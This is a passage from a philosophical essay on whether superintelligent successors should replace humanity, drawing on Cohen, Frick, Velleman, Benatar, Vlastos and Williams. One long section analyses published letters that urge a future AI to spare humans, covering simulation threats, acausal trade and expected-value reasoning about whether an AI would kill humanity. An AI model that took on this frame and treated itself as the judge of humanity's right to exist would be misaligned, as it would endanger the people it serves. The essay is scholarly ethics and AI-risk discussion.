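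This gives us an impartial reason not to hand over power carelessly, and an alien civilisation would have the same reason. It also explains how someone can value strange minds and still refuse to let just any of them rule the universe, since a ruler that didn't value other minds could prevent them from ever existing. But it relies on a disputed forecast of what such machines would be like. It also doesn't answer Shiller, who assumes that our successors would be wise, caring and happy, and that nobody would kill us to make room for them. Anyone who cares about minds of every kind has to care about those successors too.

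### Would the world be better without us?

Mogensen has considered arguments that our extinction would be good even if nobody replaced us. In the interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, he explains that most people who think so are worried about the harm we do to animals. If we only add up welfare, the animals' total could easily be larger than ours. A million humans with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 100 million, while a billion mice with a welfare of 0.2 each have 200 million. By this measure, the world would be better if the humans' extinction made room for the mice.

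This is a version of what Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. For any population of people with wonderful lives, some far larger population of people whose lives were barely worth living would be better. Mogensen imagines people who spend their lives in a stupor and occasionally hear a slightly pleasant jingle. With enough of them, a utilitarian who adds up welfare would have to prefer their world to one full of happy artists and scientists.

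We could avoid this by denying that wild animals have good lives, since many of them starve or are eaten young. Mogensen also suggests that some goods, such as autonomy, a meaningful life and knowledge of deep truths about the universe, might make the best human lives so good that no number of jingles could be better.

This might explain why no number of mice could outweigh us, but it is a dangerous argument to give a greater mind. If a few people who understand deep truths are worth more than any number of mice, a mind that understood much deeper truths might conclude that it was worth more than any number of people. To resist that conclusion, we would again have to defend a threshold that falls just below us.

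Someone who thinks only reducing suffering matters might prefer a world with no sentient beings. She would have little reason to want Shiller's successors, however happy, unless they prevented suffering elsewhere.

Mogensen still suspects that our extinction would be very bad, though he thinks these arguments should make us less sure. How we went extinct would also matter. An asteroid large enough to kill us would kill a great many animals too, and a machine that turned the Earth into paperclip factories would leave none alive. AIs that replaced us probably wouldn't farm animals for meat, but if they had strange values, they might not care what happened to wild animals.

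Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humankind continues. Its continuation seems to matter because others will survive them. But Shiller's successors would survive us too, and plenty of them would have happy lives, so anyone who thinks something would still be missing has to say what else it is. Mogensen mentions the possibility that humanity is something valuable that already exists and that we should conserve.

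### Cohen's bias towards what exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something of greater value. Suppose a sculptor offers to melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly finer one. If all that matters is how much beauty there is, we should accept. Many people would refuse, and they could still agree that the new statue would be finer.

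Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. In *personal valuing*, you value it because of its special relation to you, as you might value your grandmother's wedding ring. A jeweller has no reason to care that the ring was hers. In *particular valuing*, you value it as the particular valuable thing it is. This doesn't require a special relation, so a tourist seeing a statue for the first time could think it ought to stay as it is.

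Much of our attachment to humankind is surely personal, like people's fondness for their home town, and we can't expect a greater mind to share it. For Cohen's bias to help, an outsider must also be able to value humankind as the particular thing it is.

We can test this by putting ourselves in the greater mind's position. Suppose astronauts find a civilisation on another planet, with its own songs, jokes and burial customs. Its people aren't especially happy, and the astronauts could persuade them to have no more children and leave the planet to happier beings. Many of us would feel that something was being lost, although nobody on the planet is related to us. That suggests our reluctance to replace humankind isn't only partiality, though we may feel the loss because the aliens remind us of ourselves.

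A greater mind might still not share the bias. We could tell it that someone who would exchange anything she has for something slightly better doesn't really value any of her things, only the value in them. A conservative would find that a sad way to live, but a mind that cared only about producing as much value as possible could accept the description without objection. From its point of view, we would be asking it to keep a worse world because we liked it.

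*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples, such as the statue, don't favour his view over ordinary theories of value. An old statue may have a history that a new one lacks, for example, and someone who wants as much value as possible can count that history as part of the statue's value. The paper describes another case, *Mirrored Histories*, that does support Cohen, but only for people who already share his conservative attitude, and a greater mind might not share it.

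Cohen also suggests that we should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit our aims. This is a reason not to design our successors down to the last detail, just as it is a reason for parents not to treat a child as a project. But a superintelligence that humans had designed for a purpose might object that they didn't follow this principle when they made it.

### How much better is too much better?

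A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as non-absolute, so a large enough improvement can override it. The earlier example of two possible generations, with welfares of 60 and 90, shows how this might work. If the bias gives the human generation 20% more weight, its 60 counts as 72, which is still less than the artificial beings' 90. The bias would have to add more than 50% to favor the humans. If the successors had a welfare of 6,000 each, human lives would have to count for more than a hundred times their value.

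Cohen wouldn't have put it like this, because he claims that keeping a valuable thing can be the right response to it even when replacing it would produce more value, not that existing things contain extra value. But if his bias toward keeping existing things isn't absolute, a large enough gain in value must outweigh it, and we have no reason to expect a vastly greater mind, or successors that it designed, to be only slightly better than us. The bias is a much stronger objection to replacing us with modestly improved versions of ourselves.

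Cohen's bias also applies to anything valuable that exists. A stag beetle is valuable, so we should be reluctant to replace it with a slightly more valuable insect. Shiller mentions a stronger version of his proposal, which he finds about as plausible, that we should replace all animal life on Earth as well as humans. The bias would count against this too. But we couldn't use it to choose between people and beetles if a greater mind had room for only one of them. We would have to compare their value, and the greater mind could then ask us to include its own value in the comparison.

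In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three ways of justifying this kind of reluctance and prefers one he calls *object-affecting conservatism*. The name resembles that of the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. We might say that melting the statue down would be a loss for the statue, whereas leaving the finer statue unmade would not be a loss for anything, since that statue doesn't exist. This would explain why we should protect what we have from a merely possible improvement. But once the greater mind and its happy successors exist, we could destroy them too, and the bias applies to them as much as to us.

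### What would have to survive?

If we replaced ourselves gradually, everyone now alive could live out a full life and would lose only the chance to have human descendants. Cohen's bias therefore applies only if humankind, and not just each person in it, is an existing thing that we could lose.

The paper *'Humanity'* observes that few people, if pressed, think humanity is just all the humans now living. Most seem to mean something more like a company, which can outlast everyone who works for it. Similarly, an orchestra may be two hundred years old although none of its players is over seventy, and if it disbanded we would lose something besides the players.

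But an orchestra can also replace its violinists with people from another country, or in principle with robots, and still be the same orchestra. If humankind is like this, perhaps Shiller's successors could join it. If we raised them with our languages and songs, and told them stories about their human ancestors, they might carry on the tradition as human children would have. What is valuable about humankind would then not have ended.

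We could insist that humankind is a biological species, which no machine could join, so replacement would end it. But we would have to explain to a greater mind why it should care about the biology if the languages, songs and stories would survive without it. Shiller considers the suggestion that we are valuable because nature produced us without a plan, and replies that we have no independent reason to treat naturalness as so important. A greater mind might add that nature also produced tapeworms, so being natural is not enough to make us especially valuable.

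Perhaps humankind is the particular combination of a species and a tradition. We write love songs partly because our bodies age, and we tell jokes about death because we are going to die. Machines that learned our songs would be singing about someone else's life. This is the best answer for someone who wants to use Cohen's argument, though Shiller would point out that we could design artificial beings that aged and died, if that was good for them.

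### Frick on the value of humankind

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. This does not count against Shiller's proposal, because his successors would also live happy lives, and probably more of them. The second, which Frick favours, is that humanity has *final value* (also called intrinsic value), and that the right response to it is to sustain humanity.

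Frick compares humanity in this respect with the wonders of nature and great works of art. Someone who loves Beethoven's late quartets wants people to go on playing them, but she needn't want as many performances as possible. If the only recording were about to be destroyed, two recordings of something slightly better wouldn't make up for its loss. Similarly, a greater mind that recognised humankind's final value would have a reason to keep humankind going, and the existence of more and happier minds elsewhere wouldn't satisfy that reason.

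Frick's view also allows us to agree with Narveson and still want there to be humans in a thousand years. But Frick discusses an objection that the philosopher John Broome raises to views like Narveson's. Suppose creating extra happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, and we create a million happy machines, with existing people losing a little as a result. The loss is bad, but if the million new lives can't be ranked as an improvement, a worsening or exactly equal, the combined result may not be worse than before. The new lives were meant to make no difference, yet they have cancelled out a real loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". It is a problem for anyone who hopes to resist Shiller by saying that happy successors don't count.

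If humankind has final value, it has that value for everyone, not only for humans. The Grand Canyon's beauty, for example, would give a Martian a reason not to fill it with rubble, even if the Martian had no personal connection to the place. But humans are judging their own case when they claim that humankind has this kind of value, and a greater mind might want to know what justifies the claim.

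If humankind is valuable because it is a species with its own way of life, then every other species seems to be valuable too, including the roughly 400,000 species of beetle that biologists have described. A greater mind that accepted this answer would have many species to look after besides us. If humankind is valuable because of its science, art and moral ideas, beetles don't qualify, but the greater mind may have better science and art than we do. Frick's view at least doesn't require us to be the best, just as having a Rembrandt doesn't give us a reason to paint over a Vermeer.

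However, sustaining humankind doesn't take many humans. Shiller discusses a similar objection, that humans add to the world's diversity as pandas and gorillas do. He replies that we could design artificial beings more varied than humans, who all have much the same bodies and goals. He also says that his proposal allows for keeping a "token number" of humans in small communities, because if preserving a species is valuable in itself, the number of its members probably doesn't matter much.

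This reply is clever because it accommodates most of what Frick's argument supports, yet leaves humankind only a few villages on a planet that belongs to someone else. We could object that this would preserve humankind only as a zoo preserves tigers, because an important part of what people value about humankind is that its members decide for themselves where to go and what to do next. A reserve large enough for that might need to contain several countries, and a greater mind that took Frick seriously would have to not interfere with it.

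### Velleman on worth and comparison

Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by something of equal value, from things with dignity, which are above all price and have no equivalent. David Velleman develops this idea in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999). He argues that the proper response to a person's worth is to respect or love her, not to compare her with possible substitutes. If a couple's daughter drowns, it would be grotesque to console them by saying that an adoption agency has a cleverer girl, because that girl's cleverness has nothing to do with what they have lost.

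Unlike Cohen, Velleman doesn't have to say how large an improvement would justify replacing people. If it is a mistake to compare people's worth at all, it doesn't matter whether the proposed replacement is twice as happy or a million times as happy. The argument from greater capacities would also fail, because it depends on ranking the greater mind's worth above ours.

This isn't partiality either. Parents love their own daughter and not the neighbours', but Velleman thinks they are responding to a value that every person has. A stranger who doesn't love her should still respect her. For Kantians, that value comes from her rational nature, which a Martian or a superintelligence could also have. So the greater mind would have dignity too, and we would be wrong to replace it with a more obliging one.

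The greater mind might be puzzled that humans think of a person as irreplaceable. The idea comes naturally to us because we have one body each and can't go back to an earlier version of ourselves. But software engineers replace programs with better ones all the time. A superintelligence might delete itself without regret once it had written an improved version, and think we were sentimental for refusing to do the same. We could answer that it may do as it likes with itself, but that its view of its own replacement doesn't settle how it may treat us. This answer would convince it only if it already accepted that people aren't things to be used up.

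A greater mind would also need to know what to do when it can't save everyone. If five people are in one burning room and one is in another, most of us would save the five. We can't justify this by saying that five people are worth more than one if their worth can't be compared. Perhaps each of the five has a claim to our help, and we answer more claims by saving them. But a greater mind that was allowed to count claims could argue that a great many happy machines need electricity, and that their claims outnumber ours.

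Velleman's view treats people and beetles very differently, because a beetle has no rational nature to respect. This helps explain why killing a beetle isn't murder. But a newborn baby has no developed rational nature either, so the view has the same difficulty with babies as Buchanan's.

Most importantly, only persons who exist have dignity. A greater mind that killed a woman and put a happier being in her place would be treating her as replaceable. If it only persuaded her not to have a daughter, it would not be replacing anyone, because the daughter would never exist. Velleman's argument therefore rules out extinction by violence, but it gives much less reason to object to extinction itself, which is all that Shiller wants.

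Respecting people may protect humankind indirectly, because it includes letting them make important decisions about their own lives, and few decisions matter more to them than whether to have children. As long as enough people want children, humankind will continue, and each child will be someone nobody may replace with something better. A greater mind that respected persons couldn't stop them by force. It could still try to talk them out of having children, and if it used only good arguments and they freely agreed, someone who held Torres's equivalence view would see nothing wrong with the result. But the greater mind might be able to persuade people of almost anything, so to know whether they had freely agreed, we would have to know whether it could just as easily have persuaded them to have large families.

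## Letters to a future superintelligence: must humans show that they are worthy?

If a greater mind could persuade people not to have children, people might also try to persuade it not to kill them. A few writers have already published letters to a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, hoping that future AIs will come across them in their training text.

Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, collected about forty arguments for sparing humanity. He aimed them mainly at what he calls a Young AI, which is already cleverer than humans but is still improving itself and isn't yet all-powerful. He guessed that publishing them would improve our chances of survival by about 1%. Miller (2023) drew on Turchin's message to write a shorter letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. They ask the AI to spare humanity and apologise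 for using up its processing power. Chakrabarti (2025) revised their letter as *Epistle to the Successors*, which also asks the AI not to enslave humans, add to their suffering or ruin the ecosystems they depend on.

Chakrabarti writes that both his letter and Miller's aim not to be human-centred, by arguing from what an advanced AI might see as its own best interests. But a reason that appeals only to the AI's interests is a bribe or a threat, whereas an impartial reason would still apply to an AI that gained nothing by sparing us.

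### Bribes, threats and reputation

Many of the arguments are about how humans could be useful to the AI. Miller and his co-authors point out that if it kills everyone and then finds that it needed humans, it will have to recreate them. They also promise that most people would happily go on producing data for it to learn from. Chakrabarti suggests that it could study us to prepare for meeting other evolved species, or show the Earth to aliens as a beautiful garden. Turchin's updated *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) mentions the artist George Widener, who makes complicated pictures out of digits. Widener thinks that only a future AI will be able to solve them, and that it may keep humans alive for entertainment.

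In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin write to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which they suspect is running our world as a simulation. They say they appeal "not to morality but to instrumental value". Among other services, they offer to look for mistakes in its plans, since even a program that plays Go better than any human can blunder when someone adds one or two meaningless stones to the board. They also invite it to confirm their theory with a discreet signal, such as a large improvement in their wealth or health.

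The letter writers also appeal to fear. Miller and his co-authors warn that someone may have hidden code in the AI that will harm it if it turns on humans. They compare this to an army that pretends to retreat so that its enemy will attack recklessly. The AI might also be in a simulation that tests how it treats us. Turchin describes how Rolf Nelson tried to make this more likely in 2007 by promising that if humans ever had a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead and shut down any that destroyed their simulated humans. A real hostile AI that knew about the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't simulated.

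To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose our atoms are worth 1 unit of whatever the AI wants, and it would lose 1,000,000 units if it were shut down. If the probability that it is in such a test is *q*, then killing us has an expected gain of (1 − *q*) × 1 and an expected loss of *q* × 1,000,000. The loss is larger whenever *q* is more than about one in a million. Turchin compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth the sacrifice.

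But perhaps whoever runs the simulation wants ruthless machines and shuts down the kind ones. Turchin replies that the two possibilities don't cancel out, because only an AI that spares us can reverse its decision later. This is a fair reply unless the simulator also rewards AIs for acting quickly.

Finally, the writers ask the AI to consider its reputation. If it kills us and takes what we own, other AIs may not trust it to respect their property, and aliens may not trust it in negotiations. If it creates AIs of its own, it will want them to accept a norm against destroying one's creators. The writers also propose *acausal trade*, a deal between parties who can't communicate but can each predict what the other would do. In Miller and Turchin's example, humans in another branch of the universe make paperclips because they predict that the machine will treat humans well in this one.

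### A reply on behalf of squiggles

One reader answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI whose goal is to make as many squiggles as possible and that doesn't care about humans. In that role, the reader said it would probably keep us for a while, because keeping us would take few resources and we might help with squiggles in some way it hadn't thought of yet. But working out the best strategy was its top priority, and in time it would be able to think of everything, so we shouldn't expect its uncertainty to save us for long.

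This reply is damaging because the AI accepts the argument and still kills us later. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives an example of how protection based on usefulness can end. We haven't killed all the cows, but the number of horses fell dramatically once machines could do the horses' work.

Another reader wasn't sure that the letter gave the AI any reason to make our lives worth living. If the AI keeps humans only in case it needs them, a few thousand in cells would serve that purpose as well as billions living freely, and perhaps better, since they couldn't interfere with the squiggles. An AI that wants something to show aliens has more reason to treat us well, but only in ways the aliens could see.

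The reader who played the AI also said that a friendly AI wouldn't need any of these arguments, but some of them still seem useful. A friendly AI might care about humans but be unsure how much they should count against other things it cares about, such as happier beings or animals. A good moral reason could help it decide, though it would have no use for a bribe.

### If the AI had nothing to gain

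If the AI has established that it isn't in a simulation, that there are no aliens or rival AIs, and that humans will never be useful to it, the bribes, the threats and the appeals to reputation give it no reason to spare us. Only two or three of the fifteen parts of the 2023 letter contain a reason that might still apply.

In one argument, Miller and his co-authors ask the AI to consider that there may be a universal morality it hasn't discovered yet. This raises the possibility of a moral reason to spare us but doesn't identify one. Even here, they say that keeping humanity alive "may be beneficial to you" under the new morality, as if the AI needed a further motive to do what is right.

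In another, Miller and his co-authors suggest that if the AI isn't sentient, its preferences should count for much less than ours. This reason is impartial, and the AI couldn't escape it by offering something in exchange. But it protects us only from AIs that aren't sentient and that accept that sentience is what matters. They then weaken it by asking the AI to wait at least until humans have created sentient superintelligences. If that is why we should live, the reason no longer applies once we have built one.

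An AI could have a moral reason, as well as a self-interested one, to keep the option of changing its mind. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is dead shouldn't remove his heart, even if a mistake would do her no harm, because it could kill him. Similarly, an AI that wanted to treat humans as they deserve, but didn't yet know what they deserve, would have a reason not to do anything to them that it could never undo.

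Another reason that survives comes from Chakrabarti, who asks the AI to consult a reasonably large number of reflective humans and to have the best possible reasons for whatever it does. We generally think we owe people an explanation before we do something terrible to them, even if they can't stop us. Chakrabarti is prepared to lose the argument, and he ends by inviting the AI to make the case for and against ending humankind for our own good, an idea he takes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

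The writers also stress that sparing us would take few resources. Turchin calculates that if an AI that controlled a galaxy gave humans a millionth of its resources, we would have the energy of 100,000 stars. This doesn't give the AI a reason to spare us, but it means that a very weak reason can be enough. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one contributor notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. They add that a tiny preference for our death would be just as decisive. A strict maximiser with a better use for the $100 would also refuse to spare us, as it refused Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

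### The case against humanity

An AI that took the moral reasons seriously might ask how humans treat beings weaker than themselves. Chakrabarti expects this question and admits that the AI could reasonably complain about our history. He answers that humanity is a "work in progress", though he calls this answer inadequate. He says that evolution shaped us without regard for morality and that we have been trying, unevenly, to do better. Many people oppose factory farming, and societies have spent hundreds of years trying to end practices like slavery.

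The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks our record is bad enough that we should stop having children. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argues as follows:

1. If a species does enormous harm, and will probably go on doing it, we have a presumptive duty not to bring more of its members into existence.
2. Humans do enormous harm, by hurting and killing both people and animals.
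3. So we have a presumptive duty not to bring new humans into existence.

A presumptive duty holds unless there is a good enough reason to do otherwise, and Benatar thinks there very rarely is, if ever. He supports the second premise partly with what humans do to one another, from genocide to broken promises, but his largest numbers concern animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* gives his figures, which include over 63 billion land animals and about 103.6 billion aquatic animals killed each year. He also counts 5 billion sea creatures that fishing boats catch unintentionally and at least 115 million animals used in experiments. An average meat-eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime, or about 21 a year for someone who lives to 80.

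These numbers have since risen. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now counts more than 80 billion land animals a year, and Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated in 2024 that fishing kills over a trillion wild fish a year. The increase doesn't refute Chakrabarti's claim that humans are improving, since attitudes can change before habits do, but chickens have not yet benefited from any improvement.

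Benatar defends the first premise by asking us to imagine that some people bred animals as destructive as humans. Almost everyone would condemn the breeders. We might reply that humans also do a great deal of good, but Benatar thinks it would be very hard to show that this good makes up for the harm humans do to animals as well as to people, since saving two lives doesn't make up for one murder. He also excludes benefits to future generations, because there would be no future generations if we obeyed the duty.

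His conclusion concerns only whether we should have children. He doesn't argue that anyone should kill humans or even stop others from having children. A greater mind that agreed with him would have a reason to advise us not to have children, and perhaps to refuse to help us have them. His argument also applies beyond humans. A superintelligence that killed all of us would have caused a vast amount of death, and if it seemed likely to do the same elsewhere, it would have a presumptive duty not to make more of its kind.

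The weakest point is the first premise's prediction that the species will go on causing harm. If we stopped farming animals, most of Benatar's numbers would no longer count against having children. Parents who raise their children as vegetarians might say they have already stopped. Benatar answers that people can't know how their own children will turn out. But we don't need to be certain, because if nine out of ten such children never ate meat, their expected harm to farm animals would be far below the average.

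A greater mind might want to go further than Benatar and stop us by force, to protect animals rather than to punish us. Most of us accept that people may use force to defend a victim, but only as much as they need. A police officer may not shoot a man to stop him beating his horse if she can take away his whip. A greater mind could presumably close every slaughterhouse and supply us with meat produced without killing animals. The more powerful it was, the less plausibly it could claim that it had to kill us.

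### Merit and worth

The philosopher Gregory Vlastos distinguished merit from worth in *Justice and Equality* (1962), a distinction that would help us answer such a mind. *Merit* is what we grade people on, such as skill, courage or honesty, and some people have more of it than others. *Worth* is the value each person has as an individual, whatever her merits. Vlastos observed that we can test whether parents love a child by seeing if their affection stays constant when the child's merits change.

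He also imagined a visitor from Mars whose society treats everyone strictly according to merit. If gangsters threaten an ordinary New Yorker, the police may go to great expense to guard him. The Martian can't see why the police would take so much trouble without first finding out how much the man deserves it. We would say that he has as much right to be safe as anyone else.

Some of the letter-writers' defences of humanity would suit this Martian. Chakrabarti suggests that a few humans produce extraordinary ideas and works of art, while most of the rest sustain the civilisation that makes this possible and supply its "genetic feedstock". This gives most people only the kind of value that a stable has because it might one day house a champion. Benatar also appeals to merit, but to argue against humanity. He thinks we shouldn't judge humans by their exceptional members, because most people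 could never match their achievements. That is reasonable, but we also shouldn't judge humans by exceptionally bad members such as Genghis Khan.

If we have worth in Vlastos's sense, which doesn't depend on merit, a greater mind can't find us unworthy to live by examining our record. A firefighter rescues a man from a burning house without asking whether he is kind to his dog. But then we can't appeal to Bach or the discovery of insulin either, since those are also merits.

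Our record would still matter for other purposes. A court may take away a man's dog because he starves it, and forbid him to keep another, without anyone thinking he should die. Similarly, a greater mind might have good grounds to take animals out of human control. Many people would find this humiliating, and those who depend on farming could lose their livelihoods, but it wouldn't threaten anyone's life.

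The distinction doesn't settle how our worth compares with the greater mind's. Vlastos thought that one human's well-being and freedom are as valuable as any other human's, but a greater mind could agree with that, and agree that nobody has to earn worth, and still think it has more worth than we do. We would then face the question of thresholds again, which a clean record wouldn't have answered either.

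### Does each of us answer for the species?

A charge against humanity is also hard to apply to individual humans. A newborn baby has never harmed an animal. A woman who has campaigned against factory farming all her life has helped animals more than most people have harmed them. If a greater mind killed these two for what others had done, it would be punishing the innocent, which we condemn in human history.

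A group can be collectively responsible for harm even if some of its members are innocent. If a company poisons a river, it has to pay for the damage even if everyone responsible has retired, and the present employees may lose their bonuses. Perhaps humankind owes animals something in the same way, and all of us should contribute, including the campaigner. But what we owe animals wouldn't entitle anyone to kill us, just as a company's debts don't entitle anyone to kill its staff.

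People can't claim credit for what the species has done, as several of the letters do, and also avoid this kind of responsibility. Miller and his co-authors ask the AI to allow "the survival of your creators", although hardly anyone now alive has helped to create an AI, except perhaps by writing something that it learned from. If a goat farmer in Mongolia can share the credit for superintelligence, he seems to share the blame for battery cages too. It would be safer for him to disclaim both and ask the AI to spare him for his own sake. Chakrabarti admits in a note that, without further argument, a creation may not owe anything even to its creator.

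The greater mind would also have to apply its principle to itself. Suppose it says that humans deserve to die because they kill weaker beings for their own purposes. If such killing is wrong, then the greater mind would be doing wrong by killing humans for its own purposes. If it isn't wrong, then humans have done nothing to deserve death. In that case the greater mind could still use the argument from greater capacities, but it couldn't also call us unworthy.

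A meat-eater who asked for mercy might still seem hypocritical, but hypocrisy affects only how well placed someone is to complain. If someone burgles a burglar's house, we may not feel much sympathy for the victim, but the second burglar has still committed a crime.

Our capacity to reform matters to Benatar's argument, which depends on what humans will do next. It also matters to how much freedom a greater mind should give us, just as a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner has changed. But it can't be what gives us a right to live. Someone with advanced dementia may have no capacity to reform, and nobody thinks this makes it permissible to kill him for things he did when he was young.

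Animals would also keep dying while the AI waited for us to reform. Chakrabarti asks the AI only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years. If humans went on killing 80 billion land animals a year, 8 trillion would die in a single century. An impartial mind could hardly ignore those deaths, so it might have a duty to speed up our reform.

### Who has to prove what?

The letters consist mostly of humans giving reasons why they should live. Most people don't think they owe anybody such reasons. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the question of what makes humans so special among the objections some people have raised, but adds that most people don't raise it and simply don't want an AI to kill them or their families. Bernard Williams warned against looking for a higher court to judge humanity. But if a greater mind does judge humanity and the evidence is uncertain,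 the result may depend on who has the *burden of proof*, meaning who loses if neither side can prove its case.

Suppose that proving a claim means showing that it is at least 95% likely. We could require humans to prove that killing them would be wrong, or require the greater mind to prove that killing them would be permissible.

| Probability that killing humans is wrong | If humans have the burden | If the greater mind has the burden |
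|---|---|---|
| 99% | It spares them | It spares them |
| 60% | It kills them | It spares them |
| 10% | It kills them | It spares them |
| 1% | It kills them | It kills them |

The evidence decides the outcome only in the first and last rows. In the second row, humans die if they bear the burden of proof, even though killing them is probably wrong. In the third, they live if the greater mind bears it, even though killing them is probably permissible.

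One argument for making humans show that they are worthy is that an AI can't trust what they say about themselves. A commenter told Turchin that his arguments were weak evidence, because someone who wants to survive will argue for it whether or not he is right. Turchin answered that this doesn't apply to every argument. If he offers the AI ten paperclips for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep his side of the deal. The commenter replied that Turchin might be insincere about deals too. But even if the AI takes nothing Turchin says on trust, it can still check his reasoning. It can also examine human brains, history and behaviour far more thoroughly than we can, so it doesn't need to rely on our testimony.

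The greater mind's ability is a reason to give it the burden of proof, since losing an argument to a far more intelligent opponent would be a strange reason to execute someone. Prosecutors have to prove their case partly because they have the police and the laboratories, while the defendant may have only an overworked lawyer.

Whether we need to justify a request also depends on what we are asking for. If you ask your neighbour for a loan, you should be able to say why she should give it to you, but if you ask her not to burn your house down, she is the one who has to explain herself. Miller and Turchin ask their simulator to improve human minds, which is more like asking for a loan, as is asking for a share of the galaxies. Asking to be left alive on the planet where we already live is more like asking a neighbour not to burn your house down.

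A greater mind might prefer to skip the burden of proof and compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that killing us is wrong, *W* the cost of killing us if it is wrong, and *C* the cost of sparing us if killing us would have been permissible. It should then kill us only if:

***p* × *W* < (1 − *p*) × *C***

Equivalently, *p* must be less than *C* / (*C* + *W*). If wrongly killing us would be 1,000 times as bad as needlessly sparing us, the greater mind may kill us only if *p* is below about 0.1%. In the last row of the table, *p* is 1%, so it would then spare us whoever had the burden.

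Turchin's point about changing one's mind is a reason for *C* to be low. If the greater mind spares us today and learns next year that it needn't have, it has lost only a year's use of our resources, whereas it can't undo our deaths. However, *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, so sparing us might also have irreversible results. The greater mind could deal with this by watching our laboratories. *C* would be harder to keep low if sparing us meant leaving out an enormous number of super-beneficiaries. If that loss were as bad as wrongly killing us, the greater mind could kill us whenever *p* was below 50%.

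This protection would end if the greater mind became sure that killing us was permissible. Until then, we would have a good case that it must prove its right to destroy us, and this case doesn't depend on our being human.

For the same reason, it applies to what we do to animals. A farmer who thinks the burden of proof is on the destroyer can't expect a hen to prove her worth, especially since only he can investigate the question. He might put the probability that killing her is wrong at only 10%, much lower than for killing him, but by the standard in the table he would still have to let her live.

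## Williams's benevolent aliens: should humans refuse to justify themselves?

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that humans may favour other humans simply for being human, without needing a deeper reason. He warns that people who insist on finding one could end up agreeing to their own destruction. He also thought humans should be wary of looking for a greater mind to judge them, and a mind that had to prove its right to kill humans would still be acting as their judge.

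### Nobody is keeping score

Williams says almost every Renaissance thinker assumed that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some praised humans as the most perfect beings in creation. Luther thought humans were wretched and couldn't save themselves, but he also thought this mattered enormously to God. Williams believes there is no cosmic point of view, so things can be important to somebody but not important absolutely.

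People who call humanity an insignificant speck may think they have given up the old assumption that humanity has cosmic importance, but they are still judging humanity on a cosmic scale. If there is no test of cosmic importance, humanity can't fail it. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell made this mistake when he wrote about the tiny Earth and the pitiless universe. Frank Ramsey remarked that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

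Humans are still important to humans. A woman who pulls a child out of a river before she pulls out a dog may think only that the child matters more to us. She needn't believe that children matter more in some absolute sense.

### "It's a human being"

Critics of speciesism reply that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams answers that racists have seldom relied on race alone. When they had to defend themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false, but they at least looked like reasons. We don't back up "it's a human being" in this way. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like.

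Humans have abilities that animals lack, including language and technology. But Williams asks what these have to do with eating animals and not people. To justify the difference this way, we would have to claim that the flourishing of culture is simply better than all the amazing things other species do. We also kill insects with pesticides, although insect evolution is as spectacular as anything in nature.

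Peter Singer would replace "human" with "person" and check each individual for properties such as self-awareness and reason. Williams asks why these properties should matter if being human doesn't. If they matter because we value them, the same reason applies to human beings, whom we also value. If they matter because the world is simply better with persons in it, we are again assuming that some things have absolute importance, as if our abilities were being "cheered on by the universe".

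If Williams is right, humans don't need to claim that being cleverer ranks them above sheep, so a greater mind can't turn that claim against them. But they rely instead on loyalty to their own kind, which a greater mind doesn't share.

According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Julian Savulescu argues in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* that the difference Williams sees between racism and favouring humans is accidental. Racists could have discriminated without offering excuses, and people who favour humans could offer bad ones, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that an accidental fact about us can still be deep. But a deep attitude can be a bad one, and Williams himself says the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

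In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change the example of the fire. They find it much less plausible that we would send all the help we can if we heard that the human beings in the building were permanently unconscious, and conclude that in the original example we were responding to persons, not to humans as such. This doesn't quite follow, since someone who cared about all humans could still send fewer fire engines for those who had little to gain from rescue.

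Other habits do suggest that being human matters to us in itself. Grau cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse can't think or feel. Jeff McMahan admits that this habit is hard to justify if only an individual's own characteristics count, but he asks whether that should make us doubt the theory or the habit.

Savulescu also calls species an arbitrary category, because it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines that we discover half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that "human being" is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human.

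If Grau is right that a silicon neighbour can be human in the everyday sense, a machine that had grown up among us might think of itself as one of us and be loyal to us. It would then have a member's reason to spare us, but a greater mind that didn't think of itself as human would still lack that reason.

### An observer who felt everything

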